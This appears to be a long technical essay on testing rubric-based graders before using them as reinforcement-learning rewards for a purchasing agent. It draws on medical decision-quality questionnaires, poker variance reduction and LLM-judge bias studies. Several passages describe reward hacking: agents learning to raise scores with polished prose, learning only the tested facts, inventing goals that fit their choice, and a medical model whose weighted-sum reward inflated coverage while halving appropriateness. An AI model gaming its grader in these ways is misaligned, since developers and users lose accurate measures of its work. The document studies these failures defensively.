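The questionnaire for breast surgery has had the fullest test. In *Measuring decision quality*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012) surveyed 440 patients from four American cancer centres about two and a half years after their diagnosis. They also gave the knowledge questions to 88 clinicians and 35 healthy women with no history of breast cancer.

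As one would expect from a test of knowledge, the clinicians scored higher than the patients, averaging 88% compared with 53%. The comparison with the healthy women was less encouraging, because they averaged 49%, close enough to the patients' score that the difference could be chance. When asked which treatment leaves a higher risk of cancer returning in the same breast, 68% of the healthy women answered correctly, compared with 46% of the patients.

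The healthy women worked at one of the study sites, which may have helped them, and the patients may have forgotten what they once knew. Sepucha and colleagues cite another study in which newly diagnosed women answered soon after using a decision aid, material that explains the options and their consequences. Of these women, 98% knew that survival is the same after either operation, compared with 57% of the patients surveyed years later.

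Some patients took the test again about four weeks later. The retest reliability was 0.70, so roughly 70% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between patients and the rest from changes in their answers. Given how widely the scores varied, one patient's score would typically be off by about 12 points. That error is tolerable for comparing hospitals, where it averages out, but a reward with that much noise would often rank two similar rollouts in the wrong order.

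The results support testing people's knowledge instead of asking how sure they are. Patients rated their confidence that they had made the right decision at about 9.1 out of 10, although they got barely half the facts right. A grader that treated confidence as a sign of being well informed would have given nearly all of them top marks.

The scoring rule would need to change for an agent. Sepucha and colleagues counted "I am not sure" as wrong but scored a blank answer as a random guess, worth a quarter of a point on a question with four responses. An agent trained on this rule would learn never to admit ignorance. In the chemotherapy study, as many as 49% of patients chose "I am not sure" on a question, and Lee and colleagues recommended removing the option because it seemed to make patients look less informed than they were. But a firm needs to know when a figure from its agent, such as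 20%, is a guess, so a rubric should give an honest admission more credit than a confident error.

### Calculating the match with goals

To calculate concordance, the researchers first had each patient rate the importance of several goals from 0 to 10. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of one of two results. It has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

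where p is the probability that a woman had a mastectomy, each x is one of her ratings or the stage of her cancer, and a and the b's are the numbers that best fit the treatments the women actually had.

Three goals clearly affected the odds of a mastectomy. Each extra point a woman gave to removing the breast for peace of mind raised the odds by 88%, each point for avoiding radiation raised them by 23%, and each point for keeping the breast lowered them by 21%. A woman who gave the three goals the mastectomy group's average ratings had about 170 times the odds of a mastectomy of a woman at the same stage who gave them the lumpectomy group's average ratings.

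A patient counted as matched if the model gave her a probability of at least 0.5 and she had a mastectomy, or a lower probability and she had a lumpectomy. The researchers left out women who had a lumpectomy and then needed a mastectomy, because medical reasons had determined their treatment. Of the remaining women, 89% matched.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. Of the 383 women in the model, 272 had lumpectomies, so predicting a lumpectomy for everyone would have been right 71% of the time. The researchers also calculated the figure on the same women they had used to fit the model, which tends to inflate it. And the women rated their goals years after the operation, when those who had a mastectomy might have come to value the reasons for having one.

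A more serious problem is that the method compares each patient's treatment with what similar patients chose, and so assumes that most of them received the right treatment. If surgeons gave 95% of women a lumpectomy without asking what they wanted, a model that predicted a lumpectomy for everyone would have 95% concordance.

Something similar may have happened with chemotherapy. The model's predictions matched the treatment of 78% of 232 patients with stage I cancer, although none of the patients' goals meaningfully predicted their treatment. The useful predictors were age and whether the tumour had hormone receptors, which affects how doctors treat it. Only 43% of all the patients surveyed said a doctor had asked whether they wanted chemotherapy. Lee and colleagues suggest that doctors may have paid little attention to patients' goals, but acknowledge that the questionnaire may have left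 out the goals that mattered.

A developer could make the same mistake by inferring the right purchase from similar firms' past orders. Suppose most cautious firms bought from supplier A because nobody had told them about its late deliveries. An agent that correctly chose supplier B for a cautious firm would then lose points. Calculating each option's certainty equivalent from the firm's own risk tolerance avoids this, because the result doesn't depend on what other firms bought.

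The concordance score is also meant for groups, but a training reward must score each rollout. With the 0.5 cut-off, a woman who has a lumpectomy counts as unmatched whether her predicted probability of a mastectomy was 0.51 or 0.99. Expected loss suits an agent better because it distinguishes a near tie from a serious mistake.

Sepucha and colleagues expected matched patients to be more confident and have fewer regrets, but found no clear difference. Of the matched patients, 91% would have had the same surgery again, compared with 85% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The chemotherapy study found no clear difference either. Regret is also a doubtful standard, since a patient may regret a good decision that turned out badly.

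### Depression and colorectal cancer screening

The 0.5 cut-off would not have worked for depression. Brodney, Valentine and Sepucha (2021), in *Psychometric evaluation of a decision quality instrument for medication decisions*, surveyed 405 patients, about 70% of whom had taken antidepressants in the past year. Because so many had taken them, the model gave even the patients who did not want medication an average probability of 0.56. To calculate the matching score, the researchers instead asked patients directly whether they had wanted medication and compared their answers with what they took. By this measure, 60.5% matched. Of the 113 patients who had not wanted medication, 51 had taken it.

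Asking for a preference avoids relying on other patients' choices, but an uninformed patient may prefer a treatment that doesn't serve their goals. In this study, 83% of patients did not know that counselling and medication work equally well for mild depression. Patients whose treatment matched their preference reported less regret, averaging 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.3 for the others. Some of that difference comes from the questions themselves, because people who took a drug they didn't want will tend to say they would choose differently next time.

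Sepucha, Feibelmann and colleagues (2014), in *Development and evaluation of a new survey instrument*, studied the choice between tests for colorectal cancer. They recruited 338 people online and sent a decision aid to about half, chosen at random. Those who received it averaged 84% on the knowledge questions, compared with 64% for the rest. When asked how many people in 100 die of colon cancer, 64% of physicians answered correctly, compared with 82% of the group with the aid, presumably because the aid had just told them the answer. In the depression study, a decision aid raised scores by only about three points.

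Concordance in the screening study depended heavily on how the researchers classified people who had never been screened. They counted all of them as unmatched because guidelines recommend some form of screening, although they accepted that a person could make an informed choice to decline. Only 47% of the 150 online participants aged 50 or over matched. Among the 97 who had been screened, 73% matched, barely more than the 70% that predicting colonoscopy for everyone would have achieved.

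The researchers also combined the two scores, classing a decision as high quality only if the person matched and scored at least 84% for knowledge. Doing well on one measure could not make up for failing the other. About 21% of the online group passed. In a separate sample of 94 people from community health centres, only two reached the knowledge threshold.

| Decision | Patients' knowledge | Clinicians' knowledge | Retest reliability | Matched |
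|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 53% | 88% | 0.70 | 89% |
| Chemotherapy | 40% | 71% | 0.75 | 78% |
| Depression medication | 63% | 81% | 0.65 | 61% |
| Colorectal screening (online group) | 74% | 89% | 0.67 | 47% |

The knowledge scores separate clinicians from patients in all four studies. The matching figures are not comparable because the researchers used different rules for what counts as a match.

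### Weak validation and competing definitions

Other researchers have tried to score the conversation in which a doctor and patient decide, for example by checking whether the doctor explained the options and asked what the patient wanted. *The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making* (Gärtner, Bomhof-Roordink and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 40 such instruments. In 18 of them, an observer scores a recording of the consultation against a list of criteria, much as a model grader scores a decision record.

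These observer schemes performed poorly. Researchers had tested 15 schemes for agreement between observers, counting those that belong to mixed instruments. The evidence was positive for one scheme and negative for seven, and the studies of the other seven were too weak to tell. Questionnaires did better, but only seven had at least moderate evidence for both some form of reliability and some form of validity. Only one instrument had been tested for whether its scores detect change over time. A training reward would need this property because it has to register when an agent improves.

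Gärtner and colleagues applied strict standards in their review. They rated each validation study by its lowest score on any checklist item, and they gave one instrument a negative rating because it correlated more strongly with similar measures than its developers had predicted. They still found too little evidence to choose between instruments on measurement quality, and recommended improving the existing ones.

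Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systematic reviews and found no two identical definitions of the same concept. "Informed choice", "effective decision" and "decision quality" usually mean some combination of knowledge and consistency with the patient's values, while definitions of "informed consent" put more weight on understanding and freedom from pressure. Researchers measure knowledge much more often than consistency with values. Of the 86 trials in one of the reviews, 60 measured knowledge and 13 measured whether choices matched values.

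Few studies reported whether their measures worked. In two of the reviews, only 6% to 16% of studies gave evidence of validity. Sprosen and colleagues also rated ten of the 16 reviews at high risk of bias, mostly because the reviewers had not assessed the quality of the studies they included.

The main alternative to Sepucha's approach is the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, developed for screening. It has eight knowledge questions, four questions about the person's attitude to the test, and a record of whether they took it. A choice counts as informed if the person knows enough and acted in line with their attitude. The measure compares each choice with the person's own attitude instead of with other patients' choices. Critics object that researchers set different pass marks for knowledge, that yes-or-no categories oversimplify the choice, and that the measure doesn't assess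 how the person deliberated.

The Decisional Conflict Scale, the instrument the reviews discussed most often, measures how uncertain people feel by asking them to rate 16 statements, including one about whether they know which options are available to them. It has better evidence behind it than the Multidimensional Measure, but that evidence concerns how well it measures uncertainty. A patient who is sure of several false beliefs could get an excellent score, and so could an agent that had learned to write confidently.

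### Adapting the method to agents

A developer could give the purchasing agent a short knowledge test once it has locked its form. The questions might ask how often A has been late, what a delay costs and when the parts are needed. They would have to be specific to the purchase, just as a question about mastectomies can't test what a patient knows about treating depression. Writing them would be expensive for real purchases, but a simulator could produce the questions and answers from its own settings. The answer key should reflect the evidence the agent could have obtained, so that the agent doesn't lose marks for not knowing a figure that was hidden from it.

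Before using the test in training, the developer could compare groups that ought to score differently, as the medical researchers did. Almost any test of medical facts would separate clinicians from patients, and only the comparison with healthy women exposed a possible weakness in the surgery questionnaire. A developer should similarly include a harder comparison than a good agent against a very poor one, such as two runs of the same agent, one with A's delivery record and one with only A's sales brochure.

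Validating a questionnaire on patients assumes that they have no reason to aim for a high score. Patients completed the surgery questionnaire once or twice, in about six minutes each time, and nobody rewarded them for correct answers. An agent in training may face the same kind of question thousands of times, and could learn the ten facts on the test while neglecting an untested fact that matters more. The colorectal decision aid shows how easily people can outscore physicians on a single fact without having their expertise. The developer would therefore have to vary the questions and repeat the validation during training.

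The goals used to score an agent's concordance should also come from its principal. Patients report their own goals, but an agent that did the same could name whichever ones fitted its choice.

Even a well-tested questionnaire goes out of date. The answer key for colorectal screening gives 50 as the age at which doctors usually recommend starting, and colonoscopy as the test least likely to miss a cancer. The first answer would become wrong if a new guideline changed the age, and the second if a more sensitive test became available. A new treatment would also make the concordance score unreliable, because a model that can predict only a mastectomy or a lumpectomy cannot identify patients for whom a third option is best.

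## Testing the grader against computed expected value

Sepucha and colleagues could not calculate which operation was best for a particular woman, so they compared her treatment with the choices of similar patients. But a developer who simulates purchases sets the probabilities and costs, so a program can calculate the expected loss of every choice. The developer can then check whether the grader gives higher scores to choices with lower expected losses. This check should come before training, because an agent trained on a faulty grader will learn to exploit the fault.

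### Building the test

The developer first generates a few hundred problems with different best options. With the figures used so far, calling A before ordering is best. If the call cost 6,000 instead of 500, splitting the order would be best. If A's chance of being late were below 1%, the agent should order from A without calling, and if it were above 95%, it should order from B. If calling were best in every test problem, a grader that always gave calling the highest score would pass.

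The program should compute expected values from what the agent could have known, which is often less than the designer knows. Suppose half the suppliers in the simulation are late 10% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. A is one of the punctual ones, but the agent can see only that A was late on 2 of its last 10 orders. Bayes' rule then gives a 61.6% chance that A is punctual, so the chance that the next delivery is late is

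0.616 × 0.10 + 0.384 × 0.40 ≈ 21.5%.

A's expected cost is about 52,900, so the agent should order from B. A designer who used the true rate of 10% would put A's cost at 46,000 and score the agent's correct choice of B as a loss of 4,000.

Making an inquiry should count as an option too. An agent that guesses at A's punctuality without opening a free file has passed up the option of reading the file before deciding, and the loss should reflect that.

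When the agent makes several decisions in a row, each needs its own loss. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, a 2026 paper on whether models know when to rely on imperfect partners, computes each action's excess expected cost by assuming that every later action is the best available. By this method, if the agent calls A, A says it will be late, and the agent orders from A anyway, the call has no loss and the order has a loss of 50,000. The paper also divides each loss by the gap between the best and worst actions, so that large and small problems can be averaged together. A purchase whose options differ by 10 then counts as much as one whose options differ by 10,000, so a developer should also report the loss in money.

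For each problem, the developer writes a set of decision records that independently vary the choice, the quality of the prose and the attached result. Four choices, two styles and three results (none, good or bad) make 24 records. The plain and polished versions should contain the same facts, sources and calculations, which a program can check. Poor choices should get polished prose as often as good ones. B's cost never varies, so for an order from B the attached result is whether A would have been on time.

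The reasons in each record should lead to its choice. For example, the record that ends with an order from A could leave out the 60,000, and the one that splits the order could overlook the call. Some agents will reach the best choice by accident, perhaps because they phone every supplier about everything. Their records have zero expected loss but should get a low process score, so the developer should leave them out of the comparison with expected loss and check separately that the grader scores them low.

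### A grader that passes and one that fails

The scores below, out of 10, are invented. They show how two graders might mark the four choices when no result is attached.

| Choice | Expected cost | Expected loss | Sound grader (plain / polished) | Misled grader (plain / polished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call A first | 42,500 | 0 | 9 / 9 | 5 / 9 |
| Split the order | 47,000 | 4,500 | 7 / 8 | 4 / 8 |
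| Order from B | 50,000 | 7,500 | 5 / 6 | 3 / 7 |
| Order from A | 52,000 | 9,500 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 6 |

Both graders rank the choices correctly when the writing is equally good, so a developer who tested them only on records in a single style would see nothing wrong with either.

The difference appears when the styles are mixed. Across all eight records, the rank correlation between score and expected loss is −0.98 for the sound grader, where −1 is ideal, and −0.49 for the misled one. The records form 24 pairs with different choices. The sound grader scores the better choice higher in all 24 and the misled grader in 18. The misled grader's six errors are exactly the pairs in which the worse choice has the better prose. The developer should therefore report accuracy on these pairs separately, because the overall figure of 75% does not show that the grader gets all of them wrong. With one such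 pair from each of 200 problems, an observed accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

Polishing the prose adds four points to the misled grader's score, while moving from the worst choice to the best adds only three. An agent in training would therefore gain more from better writing than from better purchasing. The grader would rank the choices correctly again if all rollouts were equally polished. But writing can usually be made a little longer and more assured, so the agent may keep raising its score that way.

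The attached results show how far outcome bias would distort the scores if a result leaked into the record. Suppose a grader gives B a 5, and gives A a 6 after an on-time delivery but a 1 after a late one. A's average score is then

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5,

and the agent has no reason to prefer B. For the call, the developer can compare scores when A's answer is "on time" and when it is "late", which should be the same.

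Averaging the scores by type of action can also show whether the grader favors some types over others. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, had a model judge whether each step of a simulated shopping trip made progress. Before training, they found that searching and going back scored well, while choosing a product's options and buying it scored badly, because the agent usually chose the wrong things. Using those scores as rewards would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less.

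To remedy this, Fan and colleagues compared each step only with others of the same type. That would not suit the purchasing agent, because calling and ordering are different types of action, so the score would not reflect the choice between them. Fan and colleagues leave such choices to the outcome reward. They also told their grader whether each episode had succeeded, so it was not outcome-blind.

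### How games remove luck

Backgammon players have long judged moves by expected value, since a bad move can turn out well with lucky dice. To settle an argument, they use a rollout. A computer plays the position to the end many times after each candidate move and averages the results. The average is the position's equity, and the size of a mistake is the difference in equity between the move and the best alternative. The estimate depends on how well the computer plays the rest of the game, just as the value of a call depends on what the agent does with the answer.

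Poker has hidden cards as well as luck, and real matches are expensive. In 2015, professionals beat a program called Claudico by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet), which players consider a huge margin. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) note in *AIVAT* that even after 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was only borderline statistically significant.

The method estimates the value of each position and adds a correction to the final result for each chance event. The correction is the average estimate across all possible outcomes of that event, minus the estimate for the actual outcome. Corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so removing luck this way doesn't favour either player.

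The same correction works on the supplier problem. Suppose the developer estimates that an order from A costs 40,000 if it is on time and 90,000 if it is late, which understates the cost of a delay by 10,000. The average estimate is 50,000, and the corrected costs are

on time: 40,000 + 50,000 − 40,000 = 50,000

late: 100,000 + 50,000 − 90,000 = 60,000

The corrected costs average 0.8 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 60,000 = 52,000, which is A's true expected cost despite the error. The standard deviation falls from 24,000 to 4,000, so telling A from B takes 16 orders instead of 576. The correction requires the exact chance of lateness, which a developer knows in a simulation but nobody knows for a real supplier.

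AIVAT also corrects for a player's own random choices when the analyst knows that player's strategy, and it averages over the other cards the player could have held. In no-limit Texas hold'em, it cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips a hand to about 8, so a tenth of the hands were enough to reach the same conclusion. The reduction depends on how well the estimates fit the players. In a much smaller game with almost perfect estimates, the reduction was 99.8% when both players used the strategy behind the estimates, but between 48% and 75% when one of them raised and called at random. *PokerSkill* (2026) used AIVAT to evaluate language models, and found that 5,000 hands with it were as informative as about 150,000 without it.

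Burch and colleagues wanted an unbiased method partly so that players could not improve their estimated results by adapting their play to the method. A rubric grader lacks this protection, because an agent can raise its score by adapting its writing to the grader.

The guarantee also depends on choosing the estimates before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned the estimates after seeing the results of 10,000 hands involving the poker program Pluribus. They could make Pluribus either a statistically significant winner or loser from the same hands. A developer testing graders could similarly adjust the costs, the selection of problems or the pass mark, and should set all of them before looking at any scores.

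### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

A poker analyst knows the odds of every card. Helzner asks what can be learned from choices alone when nobody knows the decider's probabilities or values. He assumes a softmax rule, under which the chance of choosing option r is

P(r) = exp(αV(r)) / Σ exp(αV(j)),

where V is the option's expected utility, the sum runs over all the options available, and α is the sensitivity parameter. The best possible consequence has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. Without some such convention α would be meaningless, because halving every utility and doubling α would predict the same choices.

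If utility in the supplier problem falls linearly from 1 at a cost of 40,000 to 0 at a cost of 100,000, A's expected utility is 0.800 and B's is 0.833. An agent with α = 0 orders from each supplier half the time. With α = 20 it orders from B 66% of the time, and with α = 70, 91% of the time. At any α above zero, the more expected utility a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it.

The parameter α measures how consistently an agent's choices follow its own beliefs and values, which may be wrong. An agent that wrongly believes A is never late, and so always orders from A, has a very high α but loses money. A low α could come from carelessness or from following a rule other than expected utility.

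Many combinations of beliefs and values fit the same choices. To separate the two, Helzner added gambles with stated probabilities, where choices depend only on the decider's values. Enough varied gambles would in principle determine those values exactly. In simulations, however, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with such gambles narrowed the uncertainty about the values by only 0.8%. Doubling the ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in the sensitivity estimate, α, by 27%, so adding choices improved that estimate more than changing their type did.

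Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several urns to bet on, where the contents of some were uncertain. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five sampling temperatures, which control how random its wording is. If randomness makes a model less responsive to expected utility, α should fall as the temperature rises.

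| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 |

The decline was clear in two of the four tests, both with GPT-4o. In the urn test, its estimated α fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. The Claude results are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the insurance test could reliably detect only slopes of about 36 or steeper, so it would probably have missed a decline as large as GPT-4o's.

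The results do not show that either model is more rational. Each model first assessed every claim or urn in writing and then chose among them, so temperature could have affected either stage. Helzner also warns against comparing α between tasks with different possible consequences. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the method is of more lasting use than the figures, which are weak evidence about current agents.

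The method could be adapted to test graders, though nobody seems to have tried this. The developer would treat each comparison of two records as a choice by the grader and fit α to the results. Because the developer already knows the expected values, they would not need to infer beliefs or utilities. Adding a term for polished prose would show how much expected loss the grader overlooks when the writing is polished. For the misled grader in the table, that loss would be more than 9,500.

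### What has been tested so far

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a rubric grader's scores with computed expected value or regret. Developers usually check graders against people or stronger models. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) compared graders with expert judgments on 940 criteria, then trained a small model with each grader to see which worked best. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidate graders with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 medical answers. Such checks can find a grader that misreads its rubric, but not a bias toward fluent writing that the reference judges share.

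*Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) is closer in subject. GPT-4o marked answers to probability problems, and its scores broadly agreed with human graders' scores. But GPT-4o was given the correct solutions, which a grader of real purchases would not have.

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026), a study of student advising, comes closest to a direct test. It used records of 800 students and a rule for deciding whether each one needed help. Eight weeks into the course, 70% needed no help under the rule, but GPT-4o recommended action for 73%. According to Atkinson, a standard language-model judge ranked the advising systems by their prose and missed this excess advice. It rated a confident explanation of why a student needed a tutor above a correct but terse "no action".

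This is weak evidence about rubric graders. Atkinson's company developed the competing system, and his rule relied on hindsight because it used the students' final results. The terse system also gave no reasons, and a judge could fairly mark it down for that. Still, the study is a reason to include problems in which the best decision is to do nothing, such as skipping an inquiry that costs more than it could save.

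Other research makes it plausible that a grader could be misled. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added meaningless padding to answers. The resulting bias, on the paper's measure, was 0.547 for a very small judge and about 0.13 for the strongest ones, so better models reduced the problem but did not remove it. A majority vote among several judges did not reliably help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists another known bias, in which judges overlook faulty reasoning when the final result is correct.

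Giving the grader tools to check the facts may not be enough either. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database after an agent had moved 200 rows into it. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but a false note from a supposed expert still lowered the score it gave from 0.99 to 0.70. A developer could test for this by adding a similar note to some test records, such as a claim that a senior buyer disapproved of the order.

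### From solved problems to open ones

A grader that does well on solved problems may still fail on open ones, which can require different skills. When a record states that supplier A is late 20% of the time and that a delay costs 60,000, the grader can repeat the calculation and mark the choice against the result. In a real purchase, it has to judge whether last year's deliveries are relevant and whether the agent has understood what the firm needs. Solved problems are therefore a much better test of the grader's grasp of reasoning and the value of information than of its judgment of the frame.

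Failing this test is easier to interpret than passing it. If a grader gives higher scores to polished prose even when it could check the answer by arithmetic, it will probably do the same when no such check exists, so the developer can reject the grader.

The developer can make the test problems gradually more like real purchases while keeping the answer computable. The simulator could first state the probabilities, then provide delivery records from which to estimate them, and finally scatter the evidence through emails, some out of date and some from salespeople who promise every customer on-time delivery. If the simulator records how it generated each message, the developer can still calculate what a careful reader should believe. If the grader's accuracy falls sharply from one stage to the next, passing the first stage is weak evidence that it will judge real purchases well. The developer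 could also leave some types of decision out while adjusting the rubric, then test the grader on them.

For real purchases, the developer needs a second standard. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adjust a cheap judge's scores to match a small sample of expensive, trusted judgments, then use another small sample to check whether the adjustment still holds for each new system. On 4,961 chat prompts, 5% of which had trusted judgments, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. The check also flagged a system designed to defeat it. For purchasing, the trusted judgments could come from experienced buyers who estimate the expected loss of a few dozen orders without knowing the results. Their estimates would also contain errors, which the developer could measure beforehand by giving the buyers problems with known answers.

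The check has to continue during training, because the agent's writing changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two different models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. The agent before and after training is in effect two different models. Test records that imitate the untrained agent's plain reports cannot show how the grader will respond to the style the agent learns later. The developer should therefore rerun the test at intervals on the agent's latest reports, altering their choices and prose in the same way as before.

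## Turning criterion scores into a training reward

A grader that passes these tests gives each rollout a separate score for each criterion. Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each rollout, or for each step within it, so the developer has to combine the scores. Combining them poorly can teach the agent bad habits even if every criterion is sensible.

### The reference method

Most later work starts from the method of Gunjal and colleagues. They had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science questions. One question gives the blood values of a 65 kg man with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he needs in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why a doctor would correct only part of the deficit at first,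 and fewer for less important details.

For training, they replaced such points with a fixed weight for each label: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that meets two essential criteria and an optional one, but misses an important one, earns 2.3/3.0, or about 0.77. In the other version of the method, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing weights, but the developer can no longer see which criterion cost the answer its marks.

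Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Their main medical test was HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The trained model scored 23.9% when the grader had no rubric during training, and 31.7% when the grader compared answers with a reference answer. It scored 35.9% when the reward was an overall score based on a model-written rubric, slightly more than the 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics. The result fell to 32.0% when the model that wrote the rubrics had no reference answers.

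The overall score did better than the weighted sum, and separate rubrics did better than a single list of generic criteria for all questions. The labels seem to matter little, since removing them gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the main HealthBench comparison, so part of the gain could come from learning what that grader scores highly. The trained models also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't have this problem. But the gain over training without a rubric was at most 7% there, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

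### How a score changes the agent

Gunjal and colleagues updated their model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same task. Each rollout gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. A positive advantage makes the words and actions in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

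Suppose four rollouts of the supplier problem earn 0.9 for calling supplier A, 0.7 for splitting the order, 0.5 for ordering from B and 0.3 for ordering from A. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training discourages ordering from B, even though it is better than ordering from A, because its reward is below the group's average.

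Suppose 0.2 of each score came from the frame criterion, which all four rollouts passed. Without it, the scores would be 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the advantages would be the same. A criterion therefore adds no training signal when every rollout passes it or every rollout fails it. The developer should still keep the frame criterion, because it will affect the advantages again if the agent starts to miss deadlines in some rollouts.

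If all four scores are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the group produces no update. Nearly equal scores can still produce a large update. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap of 0.02 moves the agent about as strongly as the gap of 0.6 did. Small random grading errors can therefore steer the training when the rollouts are similar. Setting a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation would reduce the largest advantages in this group to ±0.1.

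### Binary or graded criteria

Binary criteria produce many tied groups. If each rollout passes with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group get the same result is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

If an agent calls A in only 10% of its rollouts, 43% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no such call, so the agent cannot learn to call A from those groups. A criterion with anchors at 0, 1 and 2 can still rank a rollout in which the agent opened A's delivery record above one in which it guessed.

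In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used such anchors to train a small model that rewrites questions for a search engine. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: keeping the question's meaning (weight 0.35), keeping its names and other key details (0.25), making it more specific (0.25), and writing it cleanly (0.15). Before training, they checked the grader's scores against expert grades. They then blended the rubric score with a graded measure of whether the search found the answer, so the reward was partly an outcome reward.

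Before training, a binary reward for finding the answer differed among eight rewrites of the same question in only 6.5% of groups. The graded search measure raised this share to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to about 44%.

More variation alone did not produce a better model. Searching with the unaltered question returned a passage containing the answer in the top three results 71.9% of the time. After training with the binary reward, this fell to 68.0%, and with the graded search measure it was again 71.9%. With the rubric it rose to 74.0%, even though the rubric had added few groups with a usable signal. The rubric apparently helped by ranking the rewrites in a more useful order.

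The gain is modest, but it also appeared in the final answers. Two judges that had no part in training and did not see the rubric gave those answers an average of 0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.743 for answers after training without the rubric. The test used general-knowledge questions, so it is weak evidence about financial advice.

### Average, minimum or gate

Suppose a grader scores each of the five elements of a decision from 0 to 1. The purchasing agent gets 0.9 for four of them but 0.1 for information, because it guessed how often A is late. The average is 0.74, which is high for a decision based on a guess. The minimum is 0.1, which fits the practitioners' rule that a decision is only as good as its weakest element.

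The minimum describes the decision better, but it is hard to learn from. An agent that scored 0.5 on the other four elements would also get 0.1, so it would gain nothing by improving any of them. A single mistaken low score would also remove the credit for the other elements.

The average has the opposite fault, because good marks on easy criteria can make up for a serious mistake. With the anchors proposed earlier, an agent could earn 2 each for the frame, alternatives and values and 1 for information, then leave the 60,000 out of its comparison and order from A. It would get 0 for reasoning but still total 7 points out of 10. An agent that never looked for other options, made a small arithmetic error and ordered from B might get 2, 0, 2, 1 and 1 on the five criteria in the same order, or 6 points. Both agents have a minimum of 0. The first has the higher average, even though its expected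 loss is 9,500 and the second's is 7,500.

A gate can separate the two agents by setting the reward to zero whenever an agent chooses an option that isn't the best by its own figures. The first agent then gets nothing, and the second keeps its 0.6. Breaking one of the principal's firm limits should also trigger a gate, since good research doesn't make up for buying from an unapproved supplier. Chai and colleagues also use a gate in their forecasting reward. A developer can compare these rules before training by checking which one best ranks the test records by expected loss.

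The most direct evidence on how to combine scores comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give medical advice. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how they converted the criteria into a reward. They measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case) and appropriateness (the score on physicians' criteria held out of training). The physicians' criteria include whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

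| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

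Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

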